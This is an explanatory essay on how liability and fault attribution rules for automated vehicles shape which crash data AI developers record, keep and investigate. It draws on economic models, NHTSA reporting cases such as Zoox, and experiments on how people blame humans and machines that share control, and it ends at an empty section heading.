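# How fault attribution rules shape the safety data AI developers collect

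## From an accident to a safety record: who decides what is kept

A fault attribution rule determines which party is responsible for an incident. It may come from a statute, a line of court decisions, a contract, a regulation or a company's claims manual. Courts, insurers and employers have long applied such rules to people. They now also apply them to accidents in which a person and an AI system both played a part, such as a crash that happens while the system is steering for the driver, or a collision between a driverless taxi and the motorist behind it.

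Fault attribution rules settle who pays or answers for harm, but they may also affect which safety data is kept. The company that built the AI system usually has the best view of what the system did, and after an incident its staff choose what to log, which logs to keep and which cases engineers should investigate. If those choices depend on who was found at fault, the rules also limit what anyone can later learn about the system, even when the finding was fair. Most of the evidence on this comes from automated driving, because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order.

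### Cause, fault and payment

After an accident, people tend to confuse three questions: what caused it, who was at fault, and who must pay. In a collision on a wet street, for example, the car in front braked, the car behind was following too closely, and the rain had lengthened the stopping distance. Each of these is a cause in the sense that the cars would not have collided without it. Fault is a judgement of conduct against a standard, such as how much distance a careful driver leaves. Who pays can depend on fault, but an insurance policy or a contract can also settle it in advance.

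Some institutions deliberately separate the question of what caused an accident from the question of who is liable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States. Under its regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, its investigations are not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". The board can therefore conclude that a vehicle's braking contributed to a crash without implying that the manufacturer owes damages.

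American courts connect fault to payment in a few standard ways. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and harm resulted. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was; OpenStax's *Strict and Product Liability* describes this as "liability without fault". Under comparative fault (or comparative negligence), a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the claimant's award is reduced by their share, so a claimant with $10,000 in losses and 30 percent of the fault collects $7,000. Courts can combine these rules. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* explains that US courts typically apply strict liability to defective products but still reduce the award for the victim's own carelessness.

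Fault percentages depend on the method used to divide fault, and Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, identified at least two methods with radically different outcomes. Some versions of the comparative negligence rule also have a cut-off. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom points out that a claimant with 50.1 percent of the fault then gets nothing, while one with 49.9 percent may recover a substantial sum. According to Justia, in the 75 largest US counties in 1996, the plaintiff's own negligence reduced about 16 percent of awards in tort trials, by 43 percent on average. Evidence that changes a party's share of the fault is therefore worth a good deal to whoever holds it.

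Courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, a rule that matters for automated cars. The Florida Supreme Court gave the reasons in 2001, in FindLaw's *Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales*: a driver hit from behind usually does not know why it happened, and the driver behind controls the following distance. The presumption is hard to rebut. New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant's Allegation Plaintiff's Vehicle Stopped Suddenly for No Apparent Reason* (2026) describes a May 2026 New York appeal in which the defendant made that argument and still lost on liability, although any negligence a jury finds on the front driver's part could reduce the damages. Florida judges have allowed one exception, for "abrupt and arbitrary braking" in bumper-to-bumper traffic that is speeding up, and they send those cases to a jury.

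### Who has to watch the road

Who seems obviously at fault in an accident depends on how much of the driving the machine does. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. At Level 3 the human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the people inside are passengers within the conditions the developer designed the system for, and at Level 5 they are passengers everywhere. A prototype with a safety driver aboard still counts as an ADS.

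In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for watching the road and is blamed first. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) gave a name to the person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. A driverless taxi has no such person, so the human most likely to be blamed is the counterparty, meaning the other party to the incident who was not operating the AI system, such as the driver of another car. NHTSA notes that companies reporting under earlier versions of its order sometimes confused the two categories, labelling Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2.

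### Six steps, and who controls them

An incident turns into safety knowledge only if somebody detects it, records what happened, keeps the record, investigates the incident, reports it and fixes what was wrong. The order varies a little, since a legal deadline may require a report before the investigation ends.

The developer mostly controls detection. A modern vehicle sends data to its manufacturer over a wireless link (telematics), and engineers decide which events trigger an alert. An inflated airbag is easy to detect, but hard braking that led to no collision goes unrecorded unless someone has set a threshold for it. A company that waits for a complaint will not find it either.

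The manufacturer also decides what to record beyond the regulator's minimum. Event data recorders store a car's speed, braking and throttle position just before a crash, and they save the data only if the event passes a trigger threshold or sets off a device such as an airbag. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the 2006 US standard called for five seconds of data at two readings a second, but later research showed that five seconds was often too short for crashes at intersections or off the road. In December 2024 the agency raised the requirement to twenty seconds at ten readings a second. In May 2026 it delayed the start by a year, to September 2028, with most manufacturers not required to comply fully until 2031. The delay was estimated to save industry $36 million to $90 million and had nothing to do with fault. Even the better recorder mainly documents how the vehicle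 moved, so an explanation of why the software applied the brakes has to come from the developer's own logs.

The company again decides what to keep, within legal limits. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), vehicle makers must keep records of malfunctions that may be related to safety for ten years, up from five. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2010), a malfunction qualifies if it could foreseeably be "a causative factor" in an accident or injury, even if someone else was also careless. But the 2024 rule only extends the retention period for records that manufacturers already had to keep. Someone at the company must first recognise the event as a possible malfunction, and an employee who has filed it as another driver's mistake may never do so.

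The developer usually investigates first and chooses which cases to take up. A regulator can open an investigation and demand documents, but it first has to learn of the problem. Control over reporting is more divided. The law sets the minimum that must be reported, the company decides how that applies to each case, and police, victims or journalists may give their own accounts. A regulator can press for a recall, but in practice the developer has to change the software.

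Losses along this chain multiply, because no later stage can use what an earlier one lost. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete answers from seven sectors. They grouped the work into four stages. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60 percent that it planned remedies well, 51 percent that it carried them out well and 38 percent that it evaluated them well. Multiplying the four gives a rough estimate that organisations used about 8 percent of the possible learning. The estimate rests on opinions, and organisations that investigate well probably plan well too, which would make it too low. Nineteen percent of respondents named incident reporting as the main bottleneck, and 20 percent named evaluation. Drupsteen and colleagues also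 hold that reporting needs a no-blame culture, but they take that from earlier literature and did not test it.

A judgement about fault can enter at any of the six steps. It does the most damage early on, because a company can reopen an investigation or file a late report but cannot recover a camera image that newer data have overwritten.

### One braking car under two rules

In an invented case, a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a dry street. Steam rises from a manhole, and the software mistakes it for a solid object and brakes hard. The driver behind is following a little too closely and hits the taxi. Nobody is hurt, but the taxi needs $6,000 of repairs.

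Suppose the company sorts its incidents by who was at fault. The impact triggers an alert, so the company detects the collision, and the event data recorder saves speed and braking. The camera images and the software's reading of them sit in temporary memory and are deleted after a day unless an employee flags the case. A claims handler applies the ordinary presumption about rear-end collisions and correctly enters "struck from behind, other driver at fault". The other driver's insurer pays the $6,000. No one flags the images, so they are gone by the next evening. No engineer investigates, because the file describes somebody else's mistake. If a report goes to the regulator, it describes a taxi that was hit by another car. The software doesn't change, and a week later another taxi brakes for steam on an empty street. No car is behind it, so there is no collision to trigger an alert.

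Everyone involved did their job honestly, but the taxi company also has a financial reason not to investigate further. Suppose a jury saw the software's log and put 40 percent of the fault on the company. The company would then recover $3,600 instead of $6,000, and it would also owe 40 percent of the other driver's losses. The log is discoverable, meaning the other side in a lawsuit can obtain it and use it as evidence, but only if it still exists. The Florida court's reasoning also applies in reverse here. The driver behind now cannot know why the collision happened, because the explanation for the stop is on the taxi company's computers.

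Now suppose the company asks, "What could the system have done differently?" Hard braking triggers the alert, so the car would have logged the event even on an empty street. It uploads the images and the speed and braking data. The company keeps them because braking without an obstacle could contribute to a crash, no matter who else was careless. An engineer replays the recording, sees the mistake about the steam, searches the fleet's logs for the same pattern and finds eleven more cases. Ten of those were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In its report to the regulator, the company explains why the taxi braked. The engineers correct the software, test it on all twelve recordings and release it.

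The other driver's insurer may still pay the full $6,000. Negligence law is the same in both versions, and only the company's condition for keeping and studying the data differs. Examining the system has drawbacks, because the company must store the data, spend hours reviewing harmless braking, and keep a log that the other driver's lawyer can request.

Zoox, a robotaxi company, had a similar experience in April 2024, when motorcycles rear-ended two of its test vehicles within five days, one in Las Vegas and one in San Francisco. One rider was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and the other was riding between lanes, so a claims handler might well have blamed both riders. Yet according to Zoox's *Chronology*, the software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside in one case and had wrongly anticipated a collision in the other. Zoox took interim measures and reported each crash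 to NHTSA the next day, and it updated the software of these test vehicles in July. It preliminarily concluded that neither issue was a defect, but filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position".

The regulator's method resembled asking what the system did. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes how investigators obtained data on hard braking that the software had commanded, using rate of deceleration as one criterion, and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Three had been reported to the agency under the Standing General Order, and the fourth was not reportable. The case shows that a search based on what the system did can find a crash that a reporting rule missed. However, it covers one company with 258 vehicles that already had a duty to report, so it cannot show what developers do when nobody obliges them. A duty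 to report can also apply without any finding of fault. When a Zoox vehicle drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026 and braked hard, the company notified the agency five days later because its federal exemption programme required it to, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

It is unclear how common the claims handler's version is among real developers, or whether fault rules change the data at all. If they do, they might act through the alert threshold, the claims file, the wording of a reporting duty or a lawyer's worry about discoverable records, and these call for different remedies. The evidence for these routes varies in strength and comes from economic models, experiments on blame, crash reports, court files and interviews. Data can also go missing for other reasons, chiefly the cost of recording and storing them, the trade secrets they may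 contain and the privacy of the people they describe. A missing record alone is therefore weak evidence that a fault rule was the cause.

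## What economic theory predicts about liability and the search for information

Economists who study accident law mostly ask how liability affects care, such as how fast people drive or how well a factory tests its brakes. They usually assume that everyone already knows how dangerous the activity is. But a developer looking into a minor collision does not know whether its system has a flaw, and finding out costs money. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell asked when liability gives a party enough reason to find out how dangerous its activity is.

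### When ignorance is cheaper

Shavell found that strict liability gives a party the right incentive both to learn about a risk and to take care. The party pays for all the harm it causes, so it saves a dollar for every dollar of harm that better information prevents. Under negligence, whether the party searches the right amount depends on which negligence rule the court applies. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain that Shavell compared rules under which courts consider only how much care the party took with rules under which they also consider whether it informed itself.

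Suppose, for example, that a robotaxi's braking software has a one in five chance of containing a flaw. The flaw would cause other people $1 million in losses, and a $300,000 modification would cut those losses to $100,000. A $100,000 study would determine whether the flaw exists. Without the study, the company leaves the software alone, because the modification would cost $300,000 and prevent only $180,000 of losses on average. The expected loss is then $200,000. With the study, the company modifies the software only if the flaw exists, and the expected cost, not counting the study, falls to $80,000. The study is therefore worth $120,000 to society, which is more than it costs.

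| How the court decides | Company's expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Most it would pay for a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | $0 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, judged by the true danger | $200,000 | $160,000 | $140,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what a reasonable search would have found | $200,000 | $160,000 | $120,000 |

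If a court judges the company by what it actually knew, a company that never ran the study acted reasonably in leaving the software alone and owes nothing. If it runs the study and finds the flaw, it must pay for the modification or be negligent. The company would therefore turn down even a free study, because knowing the result would cost it $60,000 on average.

A court that judges a company by the true danger, whether or not the company could have known about it, creates the opposite problem of too much incentive to investigate. A company that studies the software and modifies it has met the standard and doesn't have to pay for the $100,000 of losses that remain, so the study is worth more to the company than to society. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, another 1992 paper, by Shavell and Louis Kaplow, found this kind of excess.

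Companies have the right incentive to investigate if courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out. A company that skips a $100,000 study worth $120,000 is then negligent for that reason alone and pays for the losses. If the study had cost $130,000, the court would have excused the company for skipping it. This rule is hard to apply because the court has to estimate both the cost of a study that nobody carried out and what it was likely to show.

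Insurance complicates even the simple result for strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled cautious parties who can buy liability cover in a competitive market. A company that does not know its risk pays a premium based on the average, while a company that has investigated pays one that matches what it found, which might be much higher. A cautious company dislikes that gamble. They conclude that under both strict liability and negligence, a party can be better off not knowing its risk, even when the information is free. They acknowledge that insurers raise premiums after claims, so cover does not entirely remove the incentive to investigate.

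As Kaplow points out, information about a risk has social value only if it arrives before somebody decides how much care to take. The value of investigating a crash therefore lies in preventing later ones, and a developer that expects other people to pay for those later crashes will give less weight to preventing them.

### When a company cannot keep bad news to itself

In Shavell's 1992 analysis, the party fears the cost of the harm, but a company may also fear the information because other people will use it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their product causes. The cost of learning varies by firm, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding what it learned.

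If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good news and withhold bad news. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because some of them have no information to disclose. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that learns bad news has to publish it and loses sales, so fewer firms look for information in the first place. When demand is linear, meaning that each dollar added to the price reduces sales by the same number, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains exactly half of what its information is worth to society.

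The result also holds under negligence. In the model, firms meet the standard of care and so never pay for harm, leaving only their sales at stake. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference because buyers know the firm will compensate them for any harm and so have no reason to care about the risk. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better in their model, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information that firms do have.

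The model fits a robotaxi collision only loosely, because the motorist who hits the taxi is not the taxi company's customer and the model does not include lawsuits over past accidents. But its mechanism still applies to discoverable records, since information is worth less to a company that cannot keep it private.

### Two parties, one of them a machine

Unlike the work above, a separate group of models includes a second party who may share the blame. Most of these models build on a standard account in which two people can each make an effort to reduce the chance of an accident. Talley (2019), a Columbia law professor, works through this account in *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, and then replaces one of the people with a machine.

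When an injurer and a victim can both take precautions, an injurer who never pays for the harm takes none, and neither does a victim who is always fully compensated. A negligence rule can make both careful. The injurer meets the standard of care to avoid paying, and the victim, who bears the remaining losses, has an incentive to limit them.

The developer of an automated vehicle takes precautions long before a crash, when it decides how wide a range of situations the software should handle. In Talley's model, the vehicle avoids every accident inside that range and behaves unpredictably outside it. A court therefore has to judge the design, because asking whether the algorithm was careful at the moment of the crash makes little sense. Ordinary negligence can give both developers and human road users the right incentives, and so can strict liability with a defence that reduces or cancels the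 award if the victim was careless. Strict liability without that defence makes human road users too careless. A related 2019 paper by Talley and Friedman compares how liability rules affect the care of drivers and manufacturers.

Di, Chen and Talley (2020) added more players in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. A lawmaker picks the rule for dividing losses, a manufacturer picks the quality of its sensors while anticipating how drivers will react, and the drivers then choose how careful to be. The mix of traffic also matters. If one car in ten is automated and cars meet at random, 18 percent of encounters involve a human and a machine, and 1 percent involve two machines. In their simulations, human drivers could become less careful once they believed the roads were safer, and a well-chosen liability rule could improve the outcome.

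A common formula divides losses in proportion to how far each side fell short of the required care, so a driver who was three units short bears 75 percent of the loss if the developer was one unit short. Di and colleagues propose a different formula, pointing out that when both sides exceed the required care, the common one assigns more of the loss to whichever side was more careful.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed a "manufacturer residual liability" rule for robots in 2022. Under this rule, operators and victims pay for accidents that their own negligence caused, and the manufacturer pays when no human was negligent. The rule is meant to keep people careful and give manufacturers a reason to spend on safety research. The economists treat that research as an investment that makes accidents less likely, and it is closer to a search for information than sensor quality is.

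These models deal with care and investment, not with the decision whether to investigate a crash. In Talley's draft everyone knows the expected harm from the start, and in the model of Di and colleagues the manufacturer knows how much safety a better sensor adds. The models are still relevant because they show who pays for the accidents that remain after everyone has met their standard. Talley notes that these losses tend to fall on the victim under effective negligence and on the developer under strict liability with a defence. Shavell's reasoning then suggests that a developer under negligence, once it has met the design standard, has little financial interest in studying the crashes that still happen. Residual liability would give it an interest in some of them, but not in a crash where a careless driver hits a taxi that had braked for steam, because that crash would be attributed to the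 driver even though it contains evidence of a flaw in the taxi.

### A model of one investigation

A small model can put the developer's share of the losses and its fear of the findings side by side. It is an illustration and all its numbers are invented. After an incident, an investigation costs c and finds a fix with probability p. The fix removes a fraction r of the future harm H. Society gains from the investigation if

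prH > c.

The developer bears only a share s of the losses. It also expects extra liability e, because the findings are discoverable. It investigates only if

sprH > c + e.

If p is 0.2, r is 0.5, H is $10 million and c is $400,000, the investigation prevents $1 million of harm on average and leaves society $600,000 better off after its cost.

Suppose first that the developer bears a third of the losses and has nothing to fear from the findings. That share is close to the 33 percent of fault that a Florida jury assigned to Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its driver assistance system. The investigation costs $400,000 but is worth only $333,000 to this developer, so the developer does not investigate. Its share of the losses would have to reach 40 percent for the investigation to be worth the cost.

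Now suppose the developer bears all the losses but expects its own findings to add $700,000 in liability. Investigating would gain it $1 million but cost it $1.1 million, including that liability, so it does not investigate in this case either. It would investigate if the extra liability were below $600,000.

Bearing only part of the losses and facing extra liability can together deter a developer from investigating, even when neither would alone. A developer that bears two thirds of the losses and faces no extra liability will investigate, and so will one that bears all the losses and faces $300,000 of extra liability. A developer that bears two thirds of the losses and faces $300,000 of extra liability will not, because investigating would gain it $667,000 and cost it $700,000.

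The share s depends on more than the percentage of fault a jury assigns. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, stresses that liability deters less when victims may not sue or the injurer cannot pay in full. If a developer would be assigned half the fault but only 60 percent of victims bring a claim, s is 0.3. When another driver rear-ends the developer's vehicle, s may be close to zero, because the rear driver is usually presumed to be at fault and that driver's insurer pays without anyone pursuing the developer.

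The extra liability e can also be negative, because findings sometimes clear the developer. Its sign probably depends on who is presumed to be at fault at the start. A company whose taxi was struck from behind wins without opening its logs, so the logs can mainly hurt it, whereas they might help a company whose taxi ran into the car in front, since it starts out losing. If companies respond to this incentive, the crashes they don't investigate should be concentrated among those where the law already presumes that the other party was at fault.

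### Different causes, different remedies

Diluted responsibility and the fear of creating evidence both leave the same safety data uncollected, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If the developer's share of liability, s, is too small, the natural remedy is to increase it. An article from the Cato Institute proposes making automakers liable for the crashes of all vehicles on public roads, including those that people drive. That would bring s close to one. It might also lower e, because a claimant would no longer need the developer's logs to prove that the design was bad. But findings could still prompt new claims or support punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. And if the law keeps a defence for careless victims, as Talley recommends, the parties will still argue about the human's share of the fault.

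If fear of the findings keeps a developer from investigating, the law can protect those findings. Companies already seek this protection after a data breach by having lawyers direct the investigation so that the report is privileged. Protection doesn't change the incentive of the developer that bears a third of the losses, because its e is already zero. Protection can also weaken the incentive to investigate by lowering the developer's likely share of the losses, since the driver who hit the taxi needs the log to show that the taxi braked for no reason. If protection cut e from $700,000 to zero but also cut s from one to a third, the developer would still not investigate.

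A regulator could avoid the incentive problem by ordering firms to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms learn, it should also make them disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to exercise such control. American rules, for instance, require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Shavell reaches a similar view of safety regulation in general and finds that combining it with liability usually works better than using either alone.

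### What courts do about ignorance, lost evidence and repairs

The model may understate the risk of ignorance. American product liability law is closer to the last row of the table than to the second. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products. A developer therefore cannot defend itself simply by showing that it did not investigate. Not investigating has its own expected cost, which offsets part of e. But a claimant must first sue and show what a proper investigation would have found, and few people will do that over a $6,000 repair.

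Some areas of law go further and treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the test is hard to meet. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that lets camera images expire on their normal schedule will usually meet neither condition.

Courts can also hold missing records against a defendant. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic data that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit it was facing or could anticipate. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and nothing can replace it, the judge may order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. Since 2015, however, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the data before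 telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable. The rule is a serious threat to a company that deletes a log after a fatal crash. It is a much weaker threat when software overwrites images of a scraped bumper the next day, and it does not apply to data the company never recorded.

Evidence law protects repairs more than records of what went wrong. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, though a court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule does not cover the investigation that led to the repair. A court may therefore admit an engineer's analysis of a failure even when it excludes evidence of the software update that followed.

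In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court doubted that mass producers need even this protection and declined to apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. In the model's terms, the court expected sprH to be much larger than e. That is plausible for a defect that keeps injuring people who sue, but less so for one that mostly shows up in collisions that other drivers' insurers pay for.

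### Reasons to investigate that have nothing to do with liability

Developers also want crash data for engineering, because recordings of their cars driving badly can help them improve the cars, regardless of how a court might interpret the recordings. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that unsafe products lose a company customers and damage its reputation, and that many people who work in technology care about the effects of what they build. They regard the purely profit-seeking firm as an abstraction that is useful mainly as a worst case.

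A small engineering value is enough to change the result. If an investigation has engineering value b, the developer investigates when sprH + b exceeds c + e. The developer that bears a third of the losses investigates if b is more than about $67,000, and the one that fears $700,000 of extra liability does so if b is a little over $100,000. This seems to me the strongest objection to the pessimistic prediction, at least for companies that continually improve their software.

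The theory has limits. Engineers training a driving system may want ten thousand examples of hard braking without caring which ones led to a claim, and they can train on a recording of a crash without writing down why it happened. Askell and colleagues warn that competition to release products quickly can weaken the motives for safety. They also warn that customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, which leaves a company with less to gain from making its system safer.

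### What the models leave open

Theory can show when fault rules could reduce the search for information, but not whether they do in practice. The prediction depends on the sizes of s and e, which nobody in this literature has measured for an AI developer. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain under negligence, where a company may search too little or too much depending on what the court expects it to have known.

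The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker that weighs every cost. In a real company, claims handlers, engineers and lawyers have different budgets and concerns, and any of these groups could cause a gap in the data without anyone having weighed all the costs.

The models also leave out cars in which a person and a machine share the driving. Di and colleagues restrict their analysis to Level 5 vehicles because modeling shared control would require a much better understanding of how people and machines interact. Yet the human driver is most likely to take the blame in a Level 2 car, where control is shared. The developer's share of the blame then depends on how jurors, insurers and the public divide responsibility between driver and machine, but the models take that share as given.

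## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine share control

Elish, an anthropologist, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to judge the nearest human too harshly. She calls that person the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car body that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human takes the blame and the technology looks faultless.

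### How Elish derived the idea

Elish and Tim Hwang studied the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. They found that pilots were still held responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying, Elish explains in *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (Slate, 2016). US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

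Her clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand in such conditions had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

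American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certified autopilots. They counted an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. They did not certify the interaction between autopilot and pilot, so by their standard the pilot was the only part of the system that could have failed.

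She finds a similar pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's operation, yet it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

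Elish holds that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating, because it can form without anyone setting out to blame the operator. The system's design leaves a human with the last chance to act, and the rules treat the machine as having worked properly. Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

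Elish's evidence is historical and interpretive. She chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often blame shifts to the operator or by how much. She also writes about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She extends the idea to people who encounter the machine without operating it, such as other drivers. When Google first published the accident record of its self-driving test cars in 2015, it attributed all 12 accidents to human drivers. Ten of the accidents were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that the people behind them did not expect.

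### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020), with six colleagues, tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine that share control of a car. In their first study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with two drivers, one who drove and one who had to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In the main scenario, the first driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the second fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver deserved blame and how far each had caused the death. They rated the human about 24 points higher than the machine on these scales when the human drove and the machine was the backup, and about 16 points higher when the roles were reversed.

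A second study, with 779 participants, added cars with only one driver. In an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, give the average ratings, which combine blame and causation:

| Who was driving | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
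| Machine, with a human as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Compared with driving alone, sharing control lowered the human's rating by 3 to 6 points and the machine's by 16 to 27. But participants still gave a machine most of the blame when it was the backup driver and made the only mistake, needlessly steering into a pedestrian. In the first study's shared cars, the average rating for that mistake was 84 for a machine and 87 for a human.

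The gap was smaller in more realistic tests. When the story looked like a newspaper article, 375 participants rated the human's blame about 11 points higher than the machine's. When a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans took the same test, the gap was 2.6 points, which was still statistically significant, and 82 percent of the demographic groups blamed the human more. People seem to blame the human more, but the difference may be small among the general public.

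Awad and Levine worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly in these cases, and they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. Their ratings suggest the effect is modest. If a jury divided fault in proportion to the ratings in the table, the manufacturer of a shared-control car would bear 40 to 46 percent, or about 49 percent with the national sample's ratings. In the invented example in the previous section, a 40 percent share was enough to make an investigation worthwhile. The conversion is crude, because participants could give both drivers 100 points while a jury's percentages have to add up to 100. The Florida jury that put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla assigned the driver more fault than these ratings imply, but that is a single verdict.

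In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver had little chance of preventing the crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car has driven itself successfully for a long time, meets a situation it does not recognise and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. In one story the driver had been paying full attention, and in the other four the driver had been using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming, for a shorter or longer time.

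Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was 55.6 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the car's was 65.4 points lower. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but this hardly affected their judgement. Drivers rated 10 points less able received less than one point less responsibility, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted off made no clear difference either. Many participants explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what the manual required.

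The paper's title is a little stronger than the experiment supports. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants that the driver could not have avoided the crash. They infer this from research on how badly people supervise machines, which they did not show the participants. About four fifths of the participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car, and their median age was 25, so more experienced drivers might answer differently. Still, Beckers and colleagues point out that other studies have also found that people mainly blame the driver when both the driver and a partially automated car fail to avoid a crash.

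### The effect of a manual mode

The drivers in these stories had a duty to supervise. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also blame someone who only had the option of taking control, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that is safer than human drivers but swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half learned that the car could only drive itself, and half learned that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had not been using.

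On seven-point scales of blame, anger and liability, participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but less so with a manual mode. The same shift appeared in stories about a surgical robot, an AI system that reads X-rays and one that picks stocks. In another study, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. The manual mode made them more likely to see the owner as a cause of the accident and to imagine how the owner could have prevented it.

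People are more likely to blame the human when a car has a manual mode, even if the human has no time to use the controls. Yet in a separate study of 97 Americans, most wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10 percent more and the car drove better without it. A manufacturer can therefore sell a feature that makes other people more likely to blame the customers who buy it.

Studies of mock jurors suggest that AI advice can also affect whether professionals are held liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They found that accepting an AI system's advice to give standard care reduced doctors' risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to give non-standard care offered no similar protection. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants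 sided with the patient more often when an AI system had spotted the abnormality than when the system had missed it too. The system's stored output is evidence against the radiologist when it shows an abnormality the radiologist missed.

### When people blame the machine more

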